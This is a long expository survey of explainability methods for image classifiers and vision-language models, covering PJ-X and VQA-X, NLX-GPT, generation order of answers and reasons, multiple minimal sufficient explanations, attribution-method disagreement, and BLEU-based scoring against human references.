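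On 2,000 test photographs, annotators found every phrase correct in 61.97% of the chosen sentences, compared with 52.10% when the system chose by fluency alone. (The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures for both.) The share of correct individual phrases rose much less, from 76.64% to 77.96%. In one error, the system described a bird holding a red fruit as having a red beak.

The system can use the same scores to explain why a bird is not some other species. It collects phrases from the most similar picture of that species, finds the one that fits the current photograph worst, and negates it. A crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, for instance, because it does not have a long flat bill.

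The check compares the sentence only with the photograph, so a sentence that mentions a red eye visible in the photograph can pass even if the classifier never used that feature.

### PJ-X: a map and a sentence for one answer

Hendricks and colleagues could also draw a box around each feature that a sentence named. Annotators found the explanation more informative with boxes in 41.9% of cases and equally informative in 49.3%. Park and colleagues made pointing part of writing the explanation. Their system, PJ-X (Pointing and Justification Explanation), produces a heatmap and a sentence for the same answer. They collected two datasets of human explanations to train and test it.

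VQA-X has 28,180 photographs, 32,886 question-answer pairs and 41,817 explanations, which average just under nine words. Answers to simple questions, such as the color of a banana, need little explanation, so Park and colleagues favored questions that, by an earlier estimate, a person must be at least nine years old to answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, so that a stock explanation for each question would fail on one photograph of the pair.

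ACT-X has three explanations for each of 18,030 photographs of people doing one of 397 activities. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is [doing the activity] because", using at least ten words and without naming the activity again. For the validation and test sets of both datasets, other annotators outlined the regions that most clearly justified the answer. All of these annotators were explaining the correct answer rather than what a model had done.

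The explanations in other datasets were produced differently. Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list VQA-E and VCR. The explanations in VQA-E come from existing material about each image, question and answer. VCR has 290,000 multiple-choice questions about images, with a reason for each correct answer. A system trained on one of these datasets learns to give the kind of reasons that dataset contains.

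PJ-X first answers the question with an ordinary VQA module, which has an attention map of its own. The explaining module then takes the predicted answer and computes a new map. Let $f_{nm}$ be the image features in cell $(n, m)$ of a 14-by-14 grid, $q$ the question as a vector, $g_{nm}$ the answering module's combination of the two, and $e(\hat{y})$ a vector for the predicted answer. Leaving out constants and normalization, with trained matrices $W_1$ to $W_5$, the steps are

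$$u_{nm} = W_1 g_{nm} \odot e(\hat{y}), \qquad \alpha_{nm} = \frac{\exp\big(W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 u_{nm})\big)}{\sum_{i,j}\exp\big(W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 u_{ij})\big)}$$

$$v = \Big(W_4 \sum_{n,m} \alpha_{nm} f_{nm}\Big) \odot W_5\,q \odot e(\hat{y})$$

The weights $\alpha_{nm}$ form the heatmap and determine how much each part of the picture contributes to $v$, from which an LSTM writes the sentence. Since $e(\hat{y})$ enters at the start, the same meal photo can get one map for "healthy" and another for "not healthy". It enters again at the end together with the question, so the sentence can also reflect what people usually say about such an answer.

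PJ-X learned its map only from the sentences, without training on the human outlines. If more weight on the vegetables makes the word "vegetables" in the human explanation more probable, training increases that weight.

The map and the sentence can make up for each other's weaknesses. When asked whether a man was leaning forward, PJ-X answered "yes" and wrote that he was riding a wave. This is true but barely helps, while the map marked the evidence in the picture. For the question "Is it cloudy?", the map marked a few patches of sky, which reveal little, but PJ-X wrote of a clear blue sky without clouds.

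### How well PJ-X did

Park and colleagues had three people compare each generated sentence with a human one, without telling them which was which. A majority found the generated sentence at least as good in 45.1% of cases on VQA-X and 38.2% on ACT-X. The sample contained only items the model had answered correctly, and the explanation module received the true answer, so these figures come from favorable conditions.

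Removing the map made the sentences worse, lowering the figures to 40.1% and 21.4%. Training on general descriptions of the photographs instead of explanations gave 34.5% and 22.9%. The 2016 bird method, also trained on descriptions, reached 17.4% on ACT-X.

When the model explained predicted answers instead of true ones, its explanations on ACT-X became much less like the human ones. Their CIDEr score, which measures shared phrases and gives more weight to rare ones, fell from 58.7 to 22.0. On VQA-X it fell only from 73.4 to 71.3. Park and colleagues took the drop on ACT-X as a sign that the explanations stay consistent with the answers. For example, when the model mistook painting a room for vacuuming, it wrote that the man was pushing a vacuum cleaner.

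In a second test, people guessed whether the model had answered correctly. They saw the picture, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. The model was right in half of the cases.

| What people saw besides the picture, question and correct answer | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence from a model trained on descriptions, with map | 66.5% | 72.5% |
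| Sentence from a model trained on explanations, without map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| PJ-X: sentence trained on explanations, with map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

These gains are real, but an explanation can produce them without reflecting how the model reached its answer. It only has to reveal which answer the model chose, which is easy for a text generator that receives the answer as input. For example, if the correct activity is painting and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, anyone can infer that the model was wrong.

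Park and colleagues compared the attention maps of the answering and explaining modules with the human outlines. They ranked the 196 cells of each map by weight and calculated the rank correlation with the outlines, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On ACT-X, the correlation was 0.39 for the explaining module and 0.01 for the answering module. On VQA-X, the values were 0.34 and 0.22. They also measured how far each map's weight would have to move to match the outlines. On ACT-X, that distance was 2.54 for the explaining module and 4.78 for the answering module, which was further from the outlines than a map with equal weight everywhere (3.25).

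Park and colleagues concluded that learning to write explanations helps a model find the evidence. The resulting map succeeds as a justification because it marks what a person would point to, but it does not show where the answering module's attention fell. Attention does not fully reveal what a network used, so the 0.01 does not prove that the answering module made no use of the relevant regions. Still, users have no grounds for treating PJ-X's map as a picture of how the model decided, even when the map looks sensible.

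### From a separate writer to one language model

PJ-X had to learn to write from tens of thousands of short explanations. Later systems started with GPT-2, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The e-UG model from *e-ViL*, for example, combines GPT-2 with a separate network for images and text. The answer still came from one network and the explanation from another.

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, objected that this separation disconnects the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer. They removed the answering network. In their system, an image encoder called CLIP, whose parameters stay fixed, passes the picture to a smaller version of GPT-2. After practice on image captions, the language model learns to continue a question with a single string, which *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) gives as "the answer is", the answer, "because"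 and the explanation. The loss covers all $T$ words alike:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

The resulting model was about 15 times as fast as its predecessors and answered 83.07% of the VQA-X questions correctly, compared with 80.5% for e-UG. On e-SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither, it scored 73.91%, below e-UG's 79.5%.

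Sammani and colleagues call their model's explanations intrinsic because the same network produces the answer, and the shared parameters do connect the two. They also mention that the model can explain any other system's answer if a user inserts that answer after the question. The model writes this explanation in exactly the same way, even though the explanation cannot describe how the other system reached its answer. Using one network for both tasks therefore does not rule out justification after the fact.

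Current vision-language models can explain their answers when asked, without special training on explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of question answering on text, uses a prompt for a short answer copied from the passage, followed by one to three sentences on why the answer follows. The same model can give a bulleted list or a formal rule if the request changes, so the form of the explanation now depends on the prompt as well as the training data.

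Models still invent details in their explanations. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) considers people who cannot see the picture, such as blind users of an assistant. In one example, a model justifies its answer about the time of day by citing shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The model invented the shadows, and its explanation leaves out the clock in the picture. A sighted reader could notice this, but a blind user has only the text. Models can also misjudge their evidence. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) found that ten vision-language models tended to overstate how sufficient the available input was for their answers.

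### Answer first or reasons first

A model that writes both an answer and an explanation has to write one of them first. With $x$ for the input, $y$ for the answer and $z$ for the explanation, the two orders are

$$\text{answer first: } p(y \mid x)\,p(z \mid x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{reasons first: } p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

If a model generates its answer first, the answer influences the explanation, but the explanation cannot change the answer. If it generates its reasons first, they become part of the input for the answer, so a useful observation can correct the answer and a mistake can make it wrong. Even then, the answer may not depend on the reasons.

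When one network learns both to answer and to explain, training on the explanations also changes the parameters that produce the answers, whether the answer or the explanation comes first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites evidence that this can make answers and explanations more consistent with each other.

A stricter version of the reason-first order appeared in *e-SNLI* (2018), a dataset of explanations for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One network writes the explanation and another predicts the label from it alone, so $p(y \mid x, z)$ becomes $p(y \mid z)$. Accuracy was 83.96% when the label came first and between 81.59% and 81.71% with the stricter reason-first design. The researchers accepted the lower accuracy because the design gave them more trust that correct labels came for the right reasons.

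*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) supports part of this argument, because in the strict design the explanation must contain enough information to predict the label. But as with systems that select a rationale, this shows only what information reached the labeling network, not why the other network generated the explanation.

Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, tested two fairly small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the reasons before the answer and with the answer first. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the order. On 1,075 easier questions that require general knowledge about a picture, the order hardly mattered. On 70 harder ones, Qwen did better with the reasons first (80.0% against 75.7%) and LLaVA with the answer first (75.7% against 65.7%).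 The differences are three questions for Qwen and seven for LLaVA, too few to establish a rule.

The effect was much larger on e-SNLI-VE. For contradictions, Qwen's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2 with reasons first and 52.1 with the answer first. LLaVA again did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4.

Asking for reasons before the answer can have a large effect without improving a model's reasoning. In another task, the models chose which of two pictures matched a caption. When the first picture was correct, Qwen chose it 71.5% of the time with reasons first and 42.5% with the answer first. When the second was correct, Qwen chose it 55.5% of the time with reasons first and 82.5% with the answer first. Averaged over both cases, accuracy differed by only one point, so the order of reasons and answer mostly changed which picture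 position Qwen tended to choose.

Agreement between answers given before and after explaining is doubtful evidence that explanations reflect the model's reasoning, though Liang and colleagues treat it as a sign that they do. If written reasons guide the answer, putting them first should sometimes change it. Agreement can also come from a bias towards one option. On one version of the picture task, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time but was right in only 0.8% of cases, because it almost always chose the first picture.

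Further training on explanations made the answers agree more often on the question and e-SNLI-VE tasks, but the explanations did not always fit the answers. When asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for, the trained LLaVA correctly answered "air traffic" but then explained that they transport passengers. The training explanations are also a reason for caution, because many came from a model that had been given the correct label. Even the reason-first version was therefore trained on justifications produced after the fact.

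Other models also show no consistent advantage for either order. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), a study on text, GPT-4 was usually slightly more accurate with the answer first, and Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference. In *PRISM-Bench*, Qian, Wan and Zhao (2025) gave multimodal models 1,027 visual puzzles from civil service exams and found that reasoning first changed accuracy only marginally. Reasoning first also took much longer, and some models reached the length limit before answering.

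### Whether explaining costs accuracy

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tested in May 2026 whether the demand for an explanation makes models classify images less accurately. Each model saw one or five labeled pictures of each of two to four classes and then had to classify a new picture. The pictures showed flowers, pets, textures or everyday objects and animals. The models worked under five conditions:

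- They gave only the label.
- They wrote a short explanation in plain language.
- They listed the smallest set of visible features that supports the label.
- They listed features with their values, wrote IF–THEN rules for all classes, and named the rule that applied.
- They wrote definitions in description logic, a formal language in which a program can check conclusions. A definition might state that a class consists of exactly the images with features F3 and F4.

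The prompts placed the explanation before the label, so this tested generating the reason first. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| Plain language | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Features | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
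| Features and rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
| Description logic | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that deciding and explaining together is harder than deciding alone, because mean accuracy falls at every step. The individual models' results support a narrower conclusion. With a plain-language explanation, mean accuracy fell by about 0.2 points, much less than the standard errors of one to two points for each model. Accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for the other two. Most of the total drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest model by total parameters, which lost 12 points when it had to use description logic. Without that model, the mean falls only from 93.3% to 92.5%.

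The most likely cause is therefore the unfamiliar notation, which a language model acting as judge also scored lowest on most measures of quality. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suspect that current models have had too little training in writing formal definitions. The notation did not always lower accuracy, since LLaMA 4 Scout classified textures more accurately with description logic (86.1%) than with the label alone (76.4%).

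Classification accuracy was also a poor indicator of whether the explanations were correct. In preliminary experiments, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues found that a model could name a flower correctly while giving the wrong number of petals.

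## Why one prediction has several valid explanations

Two explanations of the same prediction often differ without either being false. An explanation is false if, for example, it gives a flower the wrong number of petals. Valid explanations can differ for at least four reasons, even when the model and the input are fixed.

Take a model that labels a photograph "surfing". The picture may contain more evidence than the model needs, so that the board alone and the wave alone would each produce the label. Two heatmaps may differ because their methods ask different questions, such as how the score responds to a slight change in a pixel and how it responds when a gray square covers a region. There may be several true reasons in the world, for instance that the person is standing on a board and that a wave is pushing the board along. Finally, two sentences may give the same reason in different words.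 (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with a separate case, in which one method gives different results for different but equivalent models.)

Given two explanations of one output, these checks tell the cases apart:

1. Ask whether one explanation could be true while the other is false. If not, they are two wordings of one reason.
2. Ask whether both would still hold if a different model, or a person, had given the same answer. If so, they are reasons in the world, and anyone can check them by looking at the photograph.
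3. If they concern the model, compute both again for the same output, with the same units (pixels or patches), baseline and fill for hidden areas. If the difference disappears, or if the methods do not allow such matching, they were answering different questions.
4. If the difference remains, show the model each marked region alone. If both regions preserve the label, the evidence is redundant. If only one does, the other explanation is incomplete or wrong.

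Two of these sources can be present at once. A girl's big smile and her team's goal are both true reasons for calling her happy. They may also be redundant evidence for a particular model, but we would have to run the model on each part of the picture to find out.

### Redundant evidence in a picture

A *minimal sufficient explanation* is a part of the input that preserves the prediction on its own and contains no smaller part that does so. A picture with redundant evidence has more than one. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to count these explanations in *One Explanation is Not Enough*.

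They divided each picture into a 7-by-7 grid and blacked out all but a chosen set of patches $N$. Let $f_c(N)$ be the probability that the model then gives to the original class $c$, and $f_c(x)$ its probability for the whole picture. The set counts as a minimal sufficient explanation if

$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\,f_c(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_c(N') < 0.9\,f_c(x)\ \text{ for every smaller part } N' \subset N$$

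If the whole picture gets 0.8, for example, the visible patches must reach 0.72 without help from the rest.

The 49 patches have about 560 trillion subsets, too many to try. Shitole and colleagues therefore used beam search, which follows only a few promising combinations. It starts with the patches that a heatmap ranks highest. At each step, it tries adding each of 15 other high-ranking patches to every combination and keeps the combinations with the highest class probability, until they reach the threshold. The number of combinations it keeps is the beam width. For comparison, they tried every combination of the ten patches that the heatmap ranked highest.

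They applied the searches to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, using a convolutional network called VGGNet. For about 80% of the images, beam search found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or about a fifth of the picture. Ten patches chosen from a Grad-CAM map were enough for only about half of the images. The fill mattered here too, since smaller sets were enough when the researchers blurred the hidden patches instead of blacking them out.

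Shitole and colleagues concluded that an image has about two explanations on average if they may not overlap and about five if they may share one patch. Their own tables do not agree on this. The following figures come from two of them:

| Search | Shared patches allowed | Mean number of explanations | Images with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations of ten patches | 0 | 1.56 | 87% |
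| Beam width 3 | 0 | 1.72 | 84% |
| Beam width 15 | 0 | 1.87 | 79% |
| All combinations of ten patches | 1 | 3.16 | 79% |
| Beam width 3 | 1 | 4.18 | 65% |
| Beam width 15 | 1 | 4.51 | 59% |

The reported percentages and means are inconsistent. According to the percentages, with a beam of width 15 and no overlap, 79% of images have one explanation, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four. These images contribute only 1.19 to the mean. To bring it up to the reported 1.87, the remaining 3% would need more than 20 explanations each, which the reported variance of 1.01 rules out. The table of means also gives two as the most common number in this setting, which contradicts the 79% with one. The same problem appears when explanations may share a patch. If the percentages are right, the average without overlap is close to 1.2, and most images have a single explanation.

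In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) reran the tool of Shitole and colleagues on 3,923 ImageNet pictures with a different network, ResNet50, and allowed no overlap. The tool found a single explanation for 2,757 pictures (70%) and an average of about 1.5 per picture. These results fall between those in the two tables. Redundant evidence is therefore common in image classification, but the claim that the average picture has two explanations is doubtful.

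Two important regions can add to each other without being redundant, that is, without being able to replace each other. In one example from Shitole and colleagues, VGGNet mistook a seashore for a shopping cart because of a fence along the coast. The fence alone gave "shopping cart" a probability of 52%, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%, but the reflection alone was not enough.

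Shitole and colleagues designed the *structured attention graph* to show several explanations at once. It starts from up to three minimal sufficient regions and shows how the class probability changes as patches are removed from each. In a test with 60 students, one group saw the graph, one saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and one saw heatmaps from another method, I-GOS. For each of ten pictures, the students chose which of two partly covered versions the network was more likely to give the original label. Students who saw the graph got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM, 5.4 for I-GOS and an expected 5 from guessing.

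The graph clearly helped, but it also listed the network's probabilities for many partly covered pictures, which is close to what the students were asked about. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores dropped significantly when the researchers showed the sufficient regions without the graph below them. So the study does not establish that knowing about several explanations is enough to help people predict the model's behavior.

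### What counts as enough

Chockler and colleagues object that the definition used by Shitole and colleagues is too broad. Suppose the model's top label for a whole picture is "dog", with a probability of 0.40. A region that gets 0.37 for "dog" passes the 90% threshold even if the model gives that region 0.50 for "cat". Chockler and colleagues do not accept such a region as an explanation of "dog".

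Their own definition comes from the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to say when one event causes another. They treat the pixels as possible causes and the label as the effect. Let $x_E$ be the picture with only the pixels in $E$ visible and a masking color everywhere else. Then $E$ is an explanation if

$$\mathrm{top}(x_E) = \mathrm{top}(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{top}(x_{E'}) \ne \mathrm{top}(x)\ \text{ for every smaller part } E' \subset E$$

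where "top" is the label with the highest probability. The definition assumes that pixels do not cause one another. This sounds odd for a picture of a cat, whose ears and eyes go together, but Chockler and colleagues point out that covering the ear in the picture leaves the pixels of the eye as they were.

The objection is right in principle but matters little at the original setting. With the threshold at 90%, the older tool's explanations for ImageNet pictures already had the right top label 94% of the time. This fell to 2% only when Chockler and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1%. Their definition is also looser in one respect, because it sets no minimum probability. A region can pass with a much lower probability than the whole picture, as long as no other label has a higher one.

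The number of explanations found for a prediction depends partly on how much of that prediction a region has to preserve. Chockler and colleagues built a tool called MULTEX, which ranks pixels by their estimated causal influence and then moves a circular "searchlight" over the picture to find separate regions that keep the label. When they required both the right top label and 90% of the original probability, MULTEX found more than one non-overlapping explanation for 48% of the ImageNet pictures. When they required only the top label, it did so for 92% of the same pictures, using the same network.

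Looking for more than one explanation can reveal faults. ResNet50 labeled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of MULTEX's explanations included part of the racket, with probabilities of about 0.23. A third, with a probability of 0.25, consisted of part of the player's shorts. A user shown only one of the racket regions would have had no reason for concern.

Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, looked systematically for several explanations of the same prediction. They train a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs whether the pixel belongs to the mask. They train it to keep the class probability high when everything outside the mask is blurred, while holding the mask to a set size. To get the next explanation, they train again from scratch with a penalty for overlapping the earlier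 masks. For a picture of a boat, five rounds marked parts of the boat, as well as water, clouds and sky.

On 752 ImageNet pictures with outlines of the labeled object, the average share of the mask that lay on the object fell from 0.68 in the first round to 0.42 in the second and 0.30 in the third. Byra and Skibbe conclude that networks also associate labels with an object's usual surroundings. That is plausible, but the drop is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the penalty pushes later masks off the object once earlier masks have taken its most useful parts. A blurred boat may also still be recognizable, so the network may not have identified it from the sharp water alone.

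### Why nobody can list them all

According to a proof by Chockler and colleagues, knowing one explanation does not make it easier to find another. Deciding whether a candidate is a further explanation is *DP-complete*. DP problems combine a claim that something exists with a claim that something else does not. Here, roughly, a region must be enough to produce the prediction, and no smaller region inside it can be enough. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, so MULTEX and similar tools approximate.

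The number of explanations can also be enormous. For a picture with $n$ pixels, it can reach but never exceed

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

The bound follows from Sperner's theorem, which concerns collections of sets in which no set contains another. Minimal explanations form such a collection, since an explanation that contained a smaller one would not be minimal. Chockler and colleagues show that the bound is attainable with a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. In an entirely green image, any set of half the pixels is a minimal sufficient explanation.

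With four pixels, this gives six explanations. With 49 patches, 24 of which must be green, it gives about 63 trillion. But at most two of these can be shown without overlap, because two already use 48 of the 49 patches. A tool could therefore correctly report two explanations or trillions for the same prediction, depending on how much overlap its user allows. Redundancy also complicates scores that depend on removing evidence.

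### Methods that answer different questions

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, 21 had often encountered disagreements, and 24 considered the raw numbers from different methods incomparable. The data scientists instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

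Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. These measures can give very different scores for the same two explanations. Suppose one method lists water (+), board (+) and sky (−) for "surfing", and another lists board (+), water (+) and sky (+). Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 2/3, rank agreement is 1/3 and signed rank agreement is 0. The two remaining measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that both explanations put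 in the same order.

The experiments covered six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. The data were criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. These two correlations are not directly comparable, because LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked a few large segments whereas the gradient methods ranked individual pixels.

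Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people from universities and companies which of two disagreeing explanations they would rely on. About a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched the person's intuition, which only makes it plausible. The paper reports that 86% of responses revealed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements, but this figure covers only the 14 people who said they met the problem in their work. Seven of them had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested using a metric.

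Sarpong and Commey replied in 2026 that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because a gradient map and a Kernel SHAP map compute different quantities. In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods use the same baseline and path, and represent absent features and alter the input in the same way. Before reporting a disagreement, a researcher should check that both methods explain the same output in the same units, compare these settings, and measure how much of the difference comes from random sampling. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly restricts its definition to comparisons between explanations that measure the same kind of influence.

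Checking the settings is good advice, and *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that a single method can also disagree with itself when its settings change. But the rule that only matched methods give informative disagreements is too strict. Take again the function that rises with its input from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, where the gradient was 0 but integrated gradients gave 1. The methods differ in exactly the ways that Sarpong and Commey list, yet someone who knows what each method computes can tell from the two results that the input raised the output and that a small further change would no longer matter.

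*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that if methods measure different things, a result from one method cannot support a general claim that a model's explanations are stable. The paper compares making such a claim to reporting statistical significance without naming the test.

### No approximation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, made precise what it means for methods to ask different questions. They showed that eight common methods, including the six in the study by Krishna and colleagues, follow one recipe. Each fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to the complicated model $f$ near the input $x_0$:

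$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models, $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ determines which changes occur, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion hide parts of the input. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad add small amounts of noise. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both scale the whole input towards zero, which fades a picture to black.

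This fits the pattern Krishna and colleagues had found in their data on criminal records. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The choice of changes $\mathcal{Z}$ seems to account for much of the disagreement among these four methods.

Han and colleagues also proved an impossibility result, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. It has three premises. An explanation is a simple model from $\mathcal{G}$ that approximates $f$; the mismatch $\ell$ is zero exactly where the two agree; and no model in $\mathcal{G}$ matches $f$ everywhere. In slightly simplified notation, let

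$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x)$$

be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is on one neighborhood of $x_0$, there is always another neighborhood on which its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof is short. Since $d$ is the best possible worst case, every simple model must be wrong by at least that much for some input, and one can choose a neighborhood that includes this input.

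The function that rises and then stays flat illustrates the theorem for inputs between 0 and 2. The line $g(x) = x$ matches $f$ exactly up to 1 but is off by 1 at the input 2, while the flat line $g(x) = 1$ matches it exactly from 1 upwards but is off by 1 at the input 0. The best compromise, $g(x) = x/2 + 1/4$, is never off by more than 1/4, so $d = 1/4$. However, it equals $f$ at only two inputs and fits each half worse than the line made for that half. If $f$ were a straight line, $d$ would be zero and one explanation could be right everywhere.

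The theorem rules out a universally best explanation but does not imply that two sensible methods must disagree about a given picture. The neighborhood on which an explanation fails may contain only inputs nobody cares about. The framework also leaves out some popular methods, such as Grad-CAM.

A user with a specific question may not need an attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found that integrated gradients and SHAP can be no better than guessing at questions such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output, because their results also depend on a baseline that may be far from the input. They recommend changing the feature, running the model many times and looking at the outputs.

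### Several reasons in the world, and several wordings

Explanations can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the model. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. Because either match alone would have burned the forest down, each is a true answer to why it burned, and neither answer makes the other superfluous or false.

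The structure is the same as for redundant evidence, but the redundancy is in the events rather than in how a model processes a picture of them. A network that labels a photograph of the scene "forest fire" may respond only to the orange color. Conversely, the tennis player's shorts are redundant evidence of a racket for one network, although they are no reason to call anything a racket. Counting a model's minimal sufficient explanations therefore does not show how many reasons a person could truthfully give. People also choose different reasons when asked, so some datasets collect several human explanations for each picture.

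Some explanations of the same prediction differ only in wording. This is the least interesting kind of difference in theory, but it matters in practice because a program that compares words can treat a paraphrase as a different reason. "She is smiling" and "there is a smile on her face" are true in the same circumstances. It is harder to tell a paraphrase from a different reason when one sentence is more specific. "The meal contains a hot dog" implies "the meal contains processed meat", but not the other way round, since the meat could be bacon. These are two reasons if the test is whether one could be true without the other, but someone who wants to know why the meal is unhealthy might regard them as one reason at two levels of detail.

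### When "valid" is too generous

These four kinds of plurality rely on more than one sense of "valid." A critic could require an explanation to be sufficient for the answer, necessary for it, used by the model, or simply true.

Sufficiency is the easiest to test, but the test uses an altered picture. If the model still answers "surfing" when it sees only the board on a black background, the board can produce the answer, but the model may have relied on the wave when both were visible. The result can also change with what surrounds the region. MULTEX tests a region with everything else masked. A label that survives this test is guaranteed to hold when less is masked only if uncovering more of the picture never changes it. That condition does not always hold, as in the occlusion experiment by Zeiler and Fergus, where the label of a partly covered dog switched to "tennis ball" because a ball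 was still visible.

Requiring evidence to be strictly necessary would leave some predictions without any explanation. If the board and the wave are each enough for the answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither is necessary. Chockler and Halpern use a weaker condition from Halpern's general definition of explanation. Some part of the explanation must belong to an actual cause, which in simple cases is a smallest set of facts that would all have to be different for the outcome to change. The board meets this condition because it and the wave together form such a set, as the two matches do.

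For images, however, the weaker condition excludes very little. Chockler and Halpern prove that any minimal sufficient region meets it if the pixels do not influence one another, can take any combination of values, and alone determine the label, and if some combination would change the label. They use "sufficient" in the strong sense, meaning that the region preserves the label whatever values the other pixels take.

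Faithfulness depends on whether the model used a reason, and neither sufficiency nor necessity fully settles that. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that existing methods do not agree on what an explanation is. Requiring only that a reason be true avoids the question of whether the model used it, so the smile and the goal can both pass as justifications.

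The tennis player's shorts show that an explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. They are sufficient for the label "racket" when the network is shown nothing else, but they are not necessary, because a region on the racket is also enough. Nobody has established whether the network used the shorts when it was given the whole photograph. They are at best weak circumstantial evidence that the picture contains a racket.

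## Scoring explanations by their likeness to human ones

The most common way to score a textual explanation automatically is to compare it with a *reference explanation*, usually one that a person wrote for the same answer. Researchers score heatmaps similarly, against regions that people have outlined. Most of the text metrics come from machine translation, summarization and image captioning. Good explanations of the same answer can differ in meaning, unlike good translations of the same sentence, which mean roughly the same thing. For example, a girl's smile and her team's goal are both good reasons for calling her happy, but a dataset may record only one of them.

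### Counting shared words

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts *n-grams*, or sequences of $n$ consecutive words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the generated sentence's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A sentence that repeats "the" gets credit only for as many as the reference contains. The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean for lengths one to four and reduces it if the sentence is shorter than the reference:

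$$\text{BLEU-4} = \min\big(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\big)\,\big(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\big)^{1/4}$$

Here $c$ is the number of words in the generated sentence and $r$ the number in the reference.

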